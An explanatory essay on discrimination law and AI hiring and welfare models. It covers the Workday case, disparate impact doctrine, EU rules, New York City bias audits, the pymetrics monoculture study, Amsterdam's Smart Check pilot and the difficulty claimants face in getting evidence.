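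Workday also argues that, for most of the people who joined, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the two sides exchanged contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. In 2025, Lin had suggested using graduation years to estimate ages when deciding whom to notify. Workday adds that the plaintiffs describe being rejected or hearing nothing both at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

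That comparison is weaker than it sounds. Most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, so a model could considerably lower older applicants' chances without changing what any one of them sees. It would help to compare the rejection rates of older and younger applicants at employers with and without each feature. These are only Workday's arguments, which the judge is due to hear on 9 March 2027.

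The dispute suggests that a claimant has to prove that a model is "one practice". This should be easy for someone suing the wholesaler, which gave one model one instruction and applied it to 200 people. Proving it across thousands of employers is harder, even when they all use the same vendor. Title VII also lets a claimant treat a whole decision-making process as one practice if she shows that its parts cannot be separated for analysis, which may help when a manager and a model decide together.

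### What the employer has to justify

Once the claimant has shown a disparity, the employer must justify the practice. Kim and Eisler expect this to be harder with a model, because the employer cannot rely on a manager's general good judgement. Pauline Kim has the opposite worry, that employers will be able to justify a model simply because it was built to predict performance. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* adds that once most employers use AI, a claimant may struggle to persuade a court that a firm could manage without it. Banks and colleagues think accuracy will put a new kind of pressure on the law, because a model that picks up on real inequalities in schooling or wealth may produce larger disparities as it becomes more accurate. When Congress passed the Civil Rights Act, by contrast, barriers such as Duke Power's diploma requirement caused both mistakes and disparities,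 so removing them often made hiring fairer and more accurate.

Both sides have a point about purpose-built screening models, but an LLM with a one-line instruction is different. Unless the wholesaler has compared the model's scores with how its staff later performed, it can't show that the scores predict job performance. It probably hasn't tested the manager's impressions this way either, but it can at least call her to testify about what she looks for in a clerk.

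### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

An employer with a good justification can still lose at the last stage if the claimant shows that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative. If the employer used a model, she can test an alternative on the same applications, which she cannot do if a manager made the decisions. Kim and Eisler cite work on "model multiplicity", the finding that developers can often build many models that predict about equally well for the same task. Some of these models will have smaller gaps between groups.

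Finding a suitable alternative is expensive for an outsider. Cen and colleagues describe a claimant who faces software that screens written applications and video interviews. She tries to train a rival model but cannot afford the computing power. She asks for the training data, and then for the model itself as a starting point, but the company says both are trade secrets and the judge agrees. She also cannot rely on mathematical methods that work on short lists of categories, because they do not work on free text and video. She may then give up, even though a suitable alternative might exist.

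The researchers' answer is that she may not need to build the alternative if she can show that one exists. They measure a model's performance by its loss. For an applicant whom the model gives probability f of doing well, the loss is −log f if she does well and −log(1 − f) if she doesn't. A prediction of 0.8 therefore costs 0.22 if it is right and 1.61 if it is wrong. They measure discrimination by the gap between the two groups' average predictions, Δ. An alternative is worth proposing if it performs at least as well and reduces the gap by more than some amount δ:

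Loss(alternative) ≤ Loss(contested)

Δ(alternative) < Δ(contested) − δ

The Pareto frontier is the curve that shows the lowest achievable loss for each size of gap. A model on the frontier cannot become fairer by this measure without predicting less well. Suppose the wholesaler's screening model has a loss of 0.50 and a gap of 0.15, while a model on the frontier with the same loss has a gap of 0.06. The claimant can then argue that the wholesaler could have reduced the gap by up to 0.09 without making the model less accurate.

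Tracing the frontier normally means training many models as large as the contested one, which would cost even more than training one rival. Cen and colleagues instead derive a formula for the frontier's shape. Most of its constants do not depend on the size of the model. The part that does should shrink in proportion to:

1/N^α + 1/D^β

Here N is the number of weights in the model, D is the number of training examples, and α and β are constants that the claimant estimates. If α is 0.5, making a model a hundred times larger cuts the first term to a tenth of its size. The claimant can therefore train a few small models (as few as seven for a given computing budget), fit the constants, and calculate where the frontier lies for a large model. She needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of N and D from the other side.

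This would greatly reduce the cost, but no court has accepted the proposal. The formula relies on simplifying assumptions about how group membership affects outcomes, and the researchers tested it on artificial data. They say they cannot be certain how courts would receive such evidence, but suggest it could at least support a request for more access.

It also suits a screening model better than a rented LLM, whose training text is not a sample of job applicants. For the LLM, the claimant can propose a cheaper change that requires no training, such as a new instruction or another vendor's model. It is harder to prove that the alternative serves the wholesaler as well, because no one knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. A claimant can more easily propose an improvement that a court can check for the model than for the manager, but only if the claimant can get the applications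 and run the model on them.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The US government now opposes disparate impact liability, the test that suits models best. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to end the use of this test "to the maximum degree possible", reconsider pending cases, and look for ways to override similar state laws.

In December 2025, the Department of Justice removed the disparate impact provision from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers organisations receiving federal money. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue under such provisions, so only agencies could enforce them. Someone disadvantaged by a federally funded organisation's model may therefore have no way to challenge the model's effects under those regulations.

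The Office of Legal Counsel followed in June 2026 with two opinions. One concludes that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers lending, creates no disparate impact liability. The other concludes that the EEOC's guidelines on Title VII are unconstitutional. Its reasoning is that an employer that can be liable for unequal results alone will protect itself by adjusting its decisions to get the right racial numbers, and that the government may not push employers into treating people differently by race. On this view, a disparity matters only as evidence that somebody probably discriminated on purpose.

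The argument builds on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam on which white candidates had done better than Black ones, saying it feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was disparate treatment of the firefighters who had done well. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that disparate impact law puts a "racial thumb on the scales" and predicted a war between that law and the Constitution. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided in April 2026, the Court narrowed a voting rights provision that Congress had written in terms of results, and told judges to focus on evidence of present-day intentional discrimination.

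Critics reply that none of this has abolished disparate impact in employment. Banks and colleagues point out that the opinions do not bind courts and cannot override *Griggs* or the 1991 law that added the doctrine to Title VII. *Callais* concerned electoral districts rather than employment. Banks and colleagues also reject the constitutional argument, saying that the Equal Protection Clause need not prevent people from identifying and correcting racial inequality. A later administration could withdraw the opinions, and workers can still sue under Title VII without the government's help.

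Plaintiffs do lose the EEOC's support, however. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the agency had earlier backed Mobley, relying on AI guidance that it later deleted. The constitutional objection is weaker against his age claim, since the Constitution lets governments distinguish by age far more freely than by race.

On the narrower reading, disparate impact law serves to expose hidden discrimination, and disparities matter only as evidence of intent. Such a rule would reach a manager more easily than a model. Kim and Eisler expect the reverse, arguing that models provide unusually clean evidence and that a court auditing a model is not second-guessing anyone's discretion. This seems optimistic. A judge may infer from a large unexplained gap in a manager's selections that she was biased, but the same gap in a model's selections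 is usually weak evidence of what anyone at the company wanted.

### When looking at the results becomes a risk

Banks and colleagues are more worried about what happens inside companies. An employer might test a screening model, find that it selects white applicants at a much higher rate than Black applicants, and then retrain it on reweighted data or switch to a slightly less accurate model with a smaller gap. Although a model can produce a racial disparity without anyone thinking about race, an employer that tries to correct the disparity is taking race into account, which could count as racial discrimination under the reasoning in *Ricci*.

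Legal scholars disagree about how this applies to technical methods of reducing bias. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang expect courts to treat most of these methods as a form of affirmative action, while Pauline Kim argues that they need not classify anyone by race. In *Ricci*, New Haven threw out the test results after candidates had spent months preparing. The Court said that employers may still consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. A wholesaler that compares several models before using any of them is therefore in a better legal position than one that changes the results after seeing who won.

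The legal uncertainty still discourages testing. An employer that measures its model's results by race now risks a suit from one group if it finds a disparity and does nothing, and from another group if it acts. The employer could more easily avoid learning about a manager's bias, because nobody could calculate it to within a percentage point. A model's bias is easier to measure, which also makes it easier to document how the employer responded.

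### European judges and the missing threshold

Under EU law, a court does not have to decide whose intent counts, because liability does not depend on intent. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that an employer is liable for direct sex discrimination whether or not it was at fault. The employer had refused to hire a woman because she was pregnant, and the court treated this as direct discrimination because only women can be refused a job for that reason. By the same logic, a model that marked applicants down for a trait that only women have would discriminate directly, even if its inputs did not include sex. Most proxies correlate much less closely with a protected trait than pregnancy does with sex, so their use would fall under indirect discrimination.

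The test is hard to apply there because judges decide case by case, without a fixed threshold. *Seymour-Smith* (1999) concerned a British rule that protected employees from unfair dismissal only after two years in the job, a condition that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met. The Court of Justice thought that these figures did not, on their face, show a considerable difference, but added that a smaller gap might be enough if it persisted for many years. When the case returned to Britain, a majority of the House of Lords found that the gap had lasted long enough to count, but accepted the government's justification for the rule. The ratio of the two rates is 0.89, so the four-fifths rule would not have flagged the gap.

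Wachter and colleagues defend this flexibility because the importance of a disparity depends on what is at stake and who suffers from it. However, it also makes it harder to build a model that complies with the law, or to check whether one does. A vendor can program a system to keep its impact ratio above 0.8, but not to meet a standard that depends on which groups a judge later decides to compare. Managers face the same uncertainty, but a manager's decisions affect one workplace, whereas a vendor may sell the same model in all 27 EU member states.

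The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes AI systems for recruitment, assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding on public benefits as high-risk. The provider, normally the company that develops the system, must check the training and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act sets no limit on how large a disparity can be, so the case law remains important.

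The Act also loosens one constraint on measuring bias in Europe. Data protection law generally forbids companies to process data on people's ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation. The Act lets providers of high-risk systems process such data in exceptional cases, when it is strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias and no other data, including synthetic data, would be enough. Providers must limit access to the data, keep it from other organisations, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The ban does not cover data on sex and age, so companies could already measure bias on those grounds. Employers that want to check their managers' decisions for bias have no matching exception.

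Under the EU AI Act, a company that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can legally become its provider. For example, a wholesaler that uses an ordinary chatbot to select sales clerks may have to examine data it has never seen. The Act set the high-risk duties to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as hiring and lending, to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

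### New York City's audits and the states

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires a numerical test for bias in software that employers use to replace or substantially assist their own judgement in hiring and promotion. An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool gives scores, she uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The combined categories can show a pattern that doesn't appear in the separate ones, as in this invented example with 50 applicants in each group.

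| Group | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 30 | 60% | 1.00 |
| White women | 20 | 40% | 0.67 |
| Black men | 20 | 40% | 0.67 |
| Black women | 30 | 60% | 1.00 |

Men and women have the same overall selection rate, 50%, and so do Black and white applicants. An auditor who compared only these rates would report a ratio of 1 for both sex and race. The biases that An and colleagues found for Black men and Black women partly cancelled out in the same way.

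The law has large gaps. The audit does not cover age or disability, so it would provide no evidence on Mobley's main claim. The law also sets no pass mark, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67 has complied and may keep using the tool unless someone sues under another law. Comparing the shares of applicants who score above the median can also mislead. If the wholesaler interviews only applicants in the top tenth, those shares do not show whether women reach the top tenth. The duty applies only when the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, so employers have some freedom to decide that it doesn't apply to them.

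Enforcement has been weak. The city can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). But the state comptroller audited the city's work in December 2025 and found that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one not complying, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law because applicants who never receive a notice have no reason to think they should have had one.

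Several states have extended their ordinary discrimination laws instead of requiring audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, or to use postcodes as a proxy for them. California's rules, in force since October 2025, make an employer's testing for bias, or lack of it, relevant when someone sues. Connecticut's SB 5, which took effect in October 2026, stops employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, so they cannot argue that the software made the decision instead of them. Mills calls this the strictest such provision in any state.

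*Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* surveyed 75 state and federal bills introduced between January 2022 and September 2024 and found that the most common approach was to test or correct a system's results. This approach is also the most exposed to the constitutional argument against disparate impact. Other bills would give applicants or workers information they have no legal right to when a person decides. One in New Jersey would entitle employees to specific written reasons for an adverse decision that came from an automated tool, whereas American employees dismissed by a manager generally have no right to be told why.

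## What the records of systems in use reveal, and who can see them

A test with invented résumés shows how a model would treat applicants, but a court usually wants to know how it treated real ones. That requires records of who applied, what the model recommended, and whom the employer then rejected. People who think models are easier to check than managers expect these records to be far better than any a manager leaves behind. Others reply that the records belong to companies with little reason to share them. The largest set that independent researchers have studied gives some support to both views.

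### Four million applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of pymetrics, a vendor that screens job applicants by how they play online games. Between December 2018 and December 2022, 3.4 million people submitted 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Each applicant played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5. About 42% of applications scored too low to be recommended. The researchers treat this as a rejection because the average position attracted 2,404 applications, more than anyone could read. They did not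 see the employers' final decisions.

An investigator could not test these models by changing an applicant's name, because names were not among their inputs. The vendor, pymetrics, tried to remove bias from every model it built, and outside researchers, in a study it funded, had confirmed that the training of seven models included this step. Its published figures, which combined all applications, showed no gap large enough to fail the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues also combined all applications and got the same result. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants, so the lowest ratio was 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90.

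But US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately, and combining jobs can hide a disparity. Suppose the wholesaler uses one vendor to fill sales and warehouse jobs, and 100 white and 100 Black people apply for each kind.

| Job | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Lower rate / higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50% | 30% | 0.60 |
| Warehouse | 50% | 60% | 0.83 |
| Both together | 50% | 45% | 0.90 |

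The combined ratio passes easily, although the ratio for sales jobs is far below four-fifths and the gap there has a z of 2.9. A Black applicant whom the model rejected for a sales job doesn't benefit when it favors other people for warehouse jobs. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, says in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that they found roughly this pattern. New York City's guidance on Local Law 144 can lead to the same problem, because its example merges a vendor's data from several employers.

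### Position by position

The researchers had enough data to test 772 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants. In 136 of them, or 17.6%, the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

Some of those 136 could be accidents, because at the 5% level chance alone would make about 39 of 772 tests look significant. Bommasani and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It ranks the p-values (the probabilities that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large) from smallest to largest, and finds the largest k for which:

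p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × 0.05

Here m is the number of tests and p₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest p-value. The first k results count as significant. To count 100 of the 772 positions as significant, for example, the hundredth p-value would have to be no more than 0.0065, a much stricter threshold than 0.05. The correction aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%. After the correction, 82 positions (10.6%) still showed adverse impact on Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the share fell from 8.5% to 5.3%.

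The researchers suggest that the uncorrected figures may be just as relevant to law enforcement, since the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate. Using uncorrected figures makes sense for a woman who wants to know about the one job she applied for, but an agency that searches hundreds of positions for the worst gaps needs the correction, because some of those gaps will be due to chance.

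The 82 positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black people, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the models with adverse impact had recommended every group at the rate of the most selected group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people. Adverse impact by sex was much rarer, affecting women in 1.75% of positions and men in 0.1%.

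These records measure the disparity very well but provide little evidence of its cause. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game uses balloons to measure tolerance for risk, and a person close to poverty may have good reasons to be cautious. The current employees whom the models learned from may also not have been diverse. She stresses that the team has no causal evidence. The researchers also don't know which applicants would have done well, or whether pymetrics could have built a fairer model that served the employer equally well. US law may not cover many of these jobs, since only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country and over half gave no country.

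Even so, nobody could produce a comparable study of managers. Adding up the decisions of 50 managers can hide one who discriminates, just as pymetrics' combined figures hid the 82 positions. But that manager would usually have made too few decisions to test separately.

### Applicants whose race nobody recorded

About 60% of the applicants had no recorded race, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask for it. Bommasani and colleagues excluded these applicants, along with positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. These exclusions left more than half of the 1,746 positions untested for adverse impact on Black applicants. The researchers expect their results to understate the total harm. The results very likely do understate the number of people affected, but the 10.6% figure could be too high or too low if the untested positions differ from the tested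 ones.

Auditors who have names and addresses often estimate race instead. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on surnames with census figures on neighbourhoods. If s is a surname and g a neighbourhood, the probability that a person belongs to racial group r is:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

The sum covers all racial groups. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a neighbourhood is home to three in every 10,000 Black Americans and one in every 10,000 white Americans. An applicant with that surname and address has a probability of being Black of:

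(0.5 × 3) / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 75%

The auditor can then count her as Black, or count her as three-quarters of a Black applicant and one-quarter of a white one.

Mistakes in these estimates usually make a disparity look smaller. In the sales job above, the true selection rates are 50% and 30%. Suppose the auditor misclassifies 20% of each group, regardless of whom the model selected. The measured rate for Black applicants becomes 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% = 34%, and the rate for white applicants becomes 46%, so the ratio rises from 0.60 to 0.74. If the auditor misclassifies 40% of each group, the ratio rises to 0.90 and the model passes.

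Mistakes in estimating applicants' race can also exaggerate a disparity. The method tends to count Black people in wealthy, mostly white neighbourhoods as white. If the model favours those addresses, the group still counted as Black leaves out Black applicants whom the model treats well, and the measured disparity is too large. An auditor therefore needs to know how often the estimates are wrong and whether the mistakes are related to the model's decisions. She could ask a sample of applicants their race and compare their answers with the estimates.

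All of this applies equally to an audit of managers. But a manager who interviews applicants usually sees their race, which the records leave out, so she can discriminate on it directly, while the auditor has to guess it.

### The same people, rejected again

Because each applicant had one identity number, Bommasani and colleagues could follow people from one employer to the next. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation from any of them. Of those who applied to ten, 4% got none. If every position had independently turned away 41.8% of its applicants, the shares would have been:

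0.418⁴ ≈ 3%

0.418¹⁰ ≈ 0.02%

The researchers did this more carefully, using each position's own rejection rate, and also found more repeated rejection than independent decisions would produce.

Part of the reason is that pymetrics stores a person's game results and reuses them if the person applies elsewhere within 330 days, so one poor performance can affect several applications. In addition, 42 of the models each served more than one employer. An applicant rejected by two employers that share a model may think that each firm assessed her separately, when one model scored her once.

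For comparison, the researchers analysed the invented applications that Kline and colleagues had sent to large firms. Repeated rejection was about as common in that data as it would be if the firms had decided independently. The researchers suggest that the difference may come from employers sharing a vendor. The comparison is weakened because Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ, and managers deciding independently might all reject the same weak candidate. Without knowing how good the real applicants were, nobody can say how much of the repeated rejection the shared vendor caused.

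When the same person is rejected many times, neither the applicant nor any one employer can see the pattern. Such repeated rejection isn't unlawful in itself, and many of those affected may have no protected characteristic in common.

The researchers could also examine what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They chose 1,000 applicants at random and had pymetrics assess them with 495 models, although changes in the company's systems left usable results for only 939. At least 52 models recommended each of these people. Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers then limited each person to models that had assessed other people who shared a model with them, an average of 145. People would have needed 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

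This exercise took 464,805 judgements, far more than any group of managers could have made.

### From games to language models

pymetrics' models are not LLMs, so the 10.6% says nothing about how often LLMs disadvantage Black applicants. The lesson about combining jobs does carry over, and matters more. An employer that uses an LLM writes its own instruction, so the same model may favour women under one instruction and men under another. A vendor's single figure for all its customers would average these together. The right thing to test is one model, with one instruction, for one job.

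Repeated rejection may also happen with LLMs. If many employers use the same LLM, an applicant's career break could count against her with all of them. Changing vendors may not help, because models from different companies can reject the same people, especially if they share training data or a base model. But different instructions and the randomness in an LLM's answers should make its decisions less alike. There are no comparable public records that would settle whether LLMs repeatedly reject the same people.

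Rerunning is harder with an LLM because its answers to the same input vary, whereas a pymetrics model always gives the same score for the same gameplay.

### Amsterdam's caseworkers and the model

Organisations seldom measure the mistakes of the people a model is meant to replace, but Amsterdam did so for the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications need investigating. The city wanted a purpose-built model, called Smart Check, to take over that decision. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and they find no wrongdoing in more than half of cases, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age.

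Journalists got the code and documents through a public records request, as they explain in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. European data protection law prevented the city from giving them individual records, so they designed tests, and the city ran them and sent back totals. These are the results for the first version of the model.

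| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last shows a bias against Dutch applicants. Measures conflicted in the same way in the COMPAS dispute. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

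The caseworkers were also biased, but in the opposite direction. They were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants, and more likely to wrongly flag women than men, while the model was more likely to wrongly flag men. The city then reweighted the training data so that non-Western applicants who had needed investigation counted for less. When it tested the new version on earlier applications, the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants almost disappeared.

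The city tried the new version on about 1,600 real applications in 2023, and the bias reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It also flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than the caseworkers at finding applications with mistakes. The city ended the pilot that November. Chance may explain part of the reversal because there were so few applications, but good results on old records did not guarantee good results on new applicants.

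The Pulitzer Center article reports that a person reviewed the same applications during the pilot, which would have allowed a direct comparison with the model. But Lighthouse Reports, which worked on the same investigation, writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers, so the city could no longer compare them. The evidence on the caseworkers' bias comes from before the pilot. It also depends on city staff's judgments about which applications deserved investigation, and the city admitted that these were open to interpretation.

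The city still learned much more about its model than about its caseworkers. Within about two years, it measured the model's bias, reweighted the training data to correct it, tested the model again and saw it fail. A caseworker's past experience can't be reweighted in this way. The city then went back to using caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased, and has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the process.

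The journalists also tested how the model treated parents, which the city had not done, and found that it wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people. Reweighting by nationality had widened this gap. But the journalists had to trust the city's totals, and when the city reran its own analysis, it could not recreate the original split between training and test data.

### Whose bias the records show

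Smart Check selected people for investigation, and a person decided what happened next. Many employers divide the work similarly, which makes their records harder to interpret. In the experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, people followed a biased AI's preferences up to 90% of the time. If the wholesaler's manager does the same, the decisions she makes with the model no longer measure her own bias.

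The field studies of employers that Bommasani and colleagues review have mixed results. In some, employers who followed a model's recommendations hired better or less conventional candidates, but in another, people's judgements were more discriminatory with algorithmic recommendations than without them.

Suppose the wholesaler's model recommends 70 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The manager invites 80% of the people it recommends and 20% of the others, whatever their sex. She will invite:

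Men: 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62

Women: 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 44

Someone who saw only the invitations might blame the manager. An investigator who also had the model's recommendations could see that she treated men and women with the same recommendation alike. This doesn't fully clear her. If the model held women to a higher standard, the women it recommended were better than the men it recommended, and an unbiased manager might have noticed and invited more of them.

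Companies have a strong reason to say that a person made the decision. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a lawsuit by two Black homeowners against the insurer State Farm. In a survey of about 800 policyholders, Black customers were 39% more likely than white customers to have to submit extra paperwork for a claim. State Farm admits to using almost two dozen automated tools but says its employees handle each claim at their own discretion. The same argument helped Wal-Mart defeat a class action. The homeowners need to know what each tool recommended on each claim and what the employee then did. The first phase of evidence-gathering produced about 14,700 pages but no data on individual claims, and the court has since ordered a second phase.

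In another case, CoreLogic, a tenant-screening company, reported that Mikhail Arroyo had a disqualifying criminal record. The record was a shoplifting charge that the authorities had already dropped. The landlord had set up the software to hide the details, so its leasing staff saw only that a record existed. The courts still treated the landlord as the decision-maker, and CoreLogic won. CoreLogic had recorded race only for applicants with a criminal record, so the claimants could not compare how often the software flagged people of different races.

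### Who holds the evidence

Cen and colleagues call the general problem the "privatization of proof". A claimant has to justify her request for evidence, but often needs that evidence to justify the request. They list seven things that companies usually have and claimants lack: the model, the data, documents about its design, logs of its use, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. Kim and Eisler attribute the shortage of successful lawsuits over algorithms to claimants' lack of information.

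The Workday case shows how a vendor and its customers can each refer plaintiffs to the other for evidence. The plaintiffs asked for applicants' outcomes at the employers that use Workday's software. Workday replied that this information belonged to the employers, and the employers sent the plaintiffs back to Workday, although the data are on Workday's servers. The plaintiffs also asked for the data Workday had used to test its skills-matching tool for bias. Workday answered that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model" and that no such data existed, even though its own fact sheet mentioned statistical tests for bias. The court accepted the answer. Workday says that separate audits directed by its lawyers are confidential legal work, a protection that can let a company measure its own bias and keep the results from the people suing it.

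Trade secrecy is another obstacle. Cen and colleagues found 24 criminal cases in which defendants disputed access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. Courts refused to order access in 21 of them. In at least one of the other three, the defence could point to a similar program in which code inspection had found a flaw that validation studies had missed.

Teachers in Houston had more success, although they never saw the full code. Their school district used secret software to score them by their students' test results, and dismissed teachers partly on the basis of those scores. The teachers' expert saw some of the code but could not reproduce the scores, because each one depended on the results of other teachers and students across the state. The judge let the vendor keep its secrets, but said the proper remedy was to overturn the policy of relying on secret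 software. The district then agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers could not verify. The teachers relied on a constitutional right to fair procedure, which binds public employers but would not help someone the wholesaler rejected.

Cen and colleagues propose a test for judges. The judge first asks whether the claimant could prove her case with what she has, and whether she could prove it with everything the company has. If the answers are no and yes, the judge compares her request with the minimum access that would let her reproduce the alleged wrong:

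(benefit of requested access) / (risk of requested access) ≥ (benefit of minimum access) / (risk of minimum access)

If the request passes, the company may still offer something less sensitive that would serve her equally well, such as a secure system in which an independent expert tests the model. For the wholesaler's applicant, the minimum might be permission to query the model, the instruction the wholesaler gave it, and a sample of anonymised applications. She probably would not get the model's weights. The test's weakness is that someone has to put a figure on each benefit and risk, and the company knows most about the risks. But it is useful to let one kind of access replace another, because a claimant who can run the model on enough applications may not need its code.

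Researchers cannot get a court order for a company's records simply to study them. Bommasani and colleagues had their data because pymetrics agreed to share them. The company could remove confidential information from the paper but could not otherwise block it. The team could not pass the data on and had to delete them when the agreement ended, so other researchers cannot check the results without a new agreement. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*, reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and they suggest that legislators consider requiring access, as the EU already does for the largest online platforms.

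### A secret that did not excuse the police

British judges took a different approach in *R (Bridges) v. South Wales Police* (2020). The police had used facial recognition software to compare faces in Cardiff crowds with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, argued among other things that they had not properly considered whether the software made more mistakes with women and ethnic minorities. Public bodies in Britain must by law consider how their policies affect such groups.

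The manufacturer would not reveal the details of its training data. The Court of Appeal thought this understandable for a business, but held that the police still had to meet their own duty. The police had never tried to satisfy themselves, directly or through independent checks, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. Bridges won this point even though the court did not find that the software was biased.

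The police also argued that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The court replied that people make mistakes too, particularly when they identify faces. The police had records of the sex and race of the people the software had matched, but the software deleted everyone else's face almost immediately. This protected the crowd's privacy, but it also made it impossible to calculate how often the software wrongly matched people from each group.

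The duty in *Bridges* would require a city council to investigate a model before using it to choose staff, even if no applicant had complained. It doesn't bind a private wholesaler, which can buy a model without asking the vendor anything.

### What a court can get from a human employer

Employers also resist handing over evidence about human decision-makers. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a sex discrimination case from the early 2000s, Laura Zubulake wanted emails that her former employer, a bank, had stored on backup tapes. The bank objected to the cost of restoring them. The judge ordered it to restore a small sample first, saw that the emails were useful, and then made Zubulake pay part of the cost of restoring the rest. After it emerged that the bank's staff had deleted some relevant emails, the judge told the jury it could assume those emails would have hurt the bank's case. In 2005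 the jury awarded her about $29 million.

Emails like these can reveal a motive, but a model's records cannot. The people who chose the model and wrote its instruction may have sent revealing emails too, but often they will have had no motive to discriminate. But much of what matters about a manager's decision is never recorded. US employers must generally keep applications and other hiring records for a year, though a manager who takes no interview notes has none to keep. California now requires employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the systems' logs for at least six months.

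If the wholesaler has kept the applications, the instruction and the model's answers, a court's expert can measure the gap for this one job and look for its cause better than she could by questioning the manager. The rejected applicant can see none of this unless she sues. Even then, the wholesaler's records may not be enough. A court can call the manager as a witness, but the model belongs to a vendor that may not be a party to the case. Courts protect outsiders more strongly than parties against demands for evidence, and the vendor doesn't have to keep an old version of its model running under the rules that make the wholesaler keep its records.
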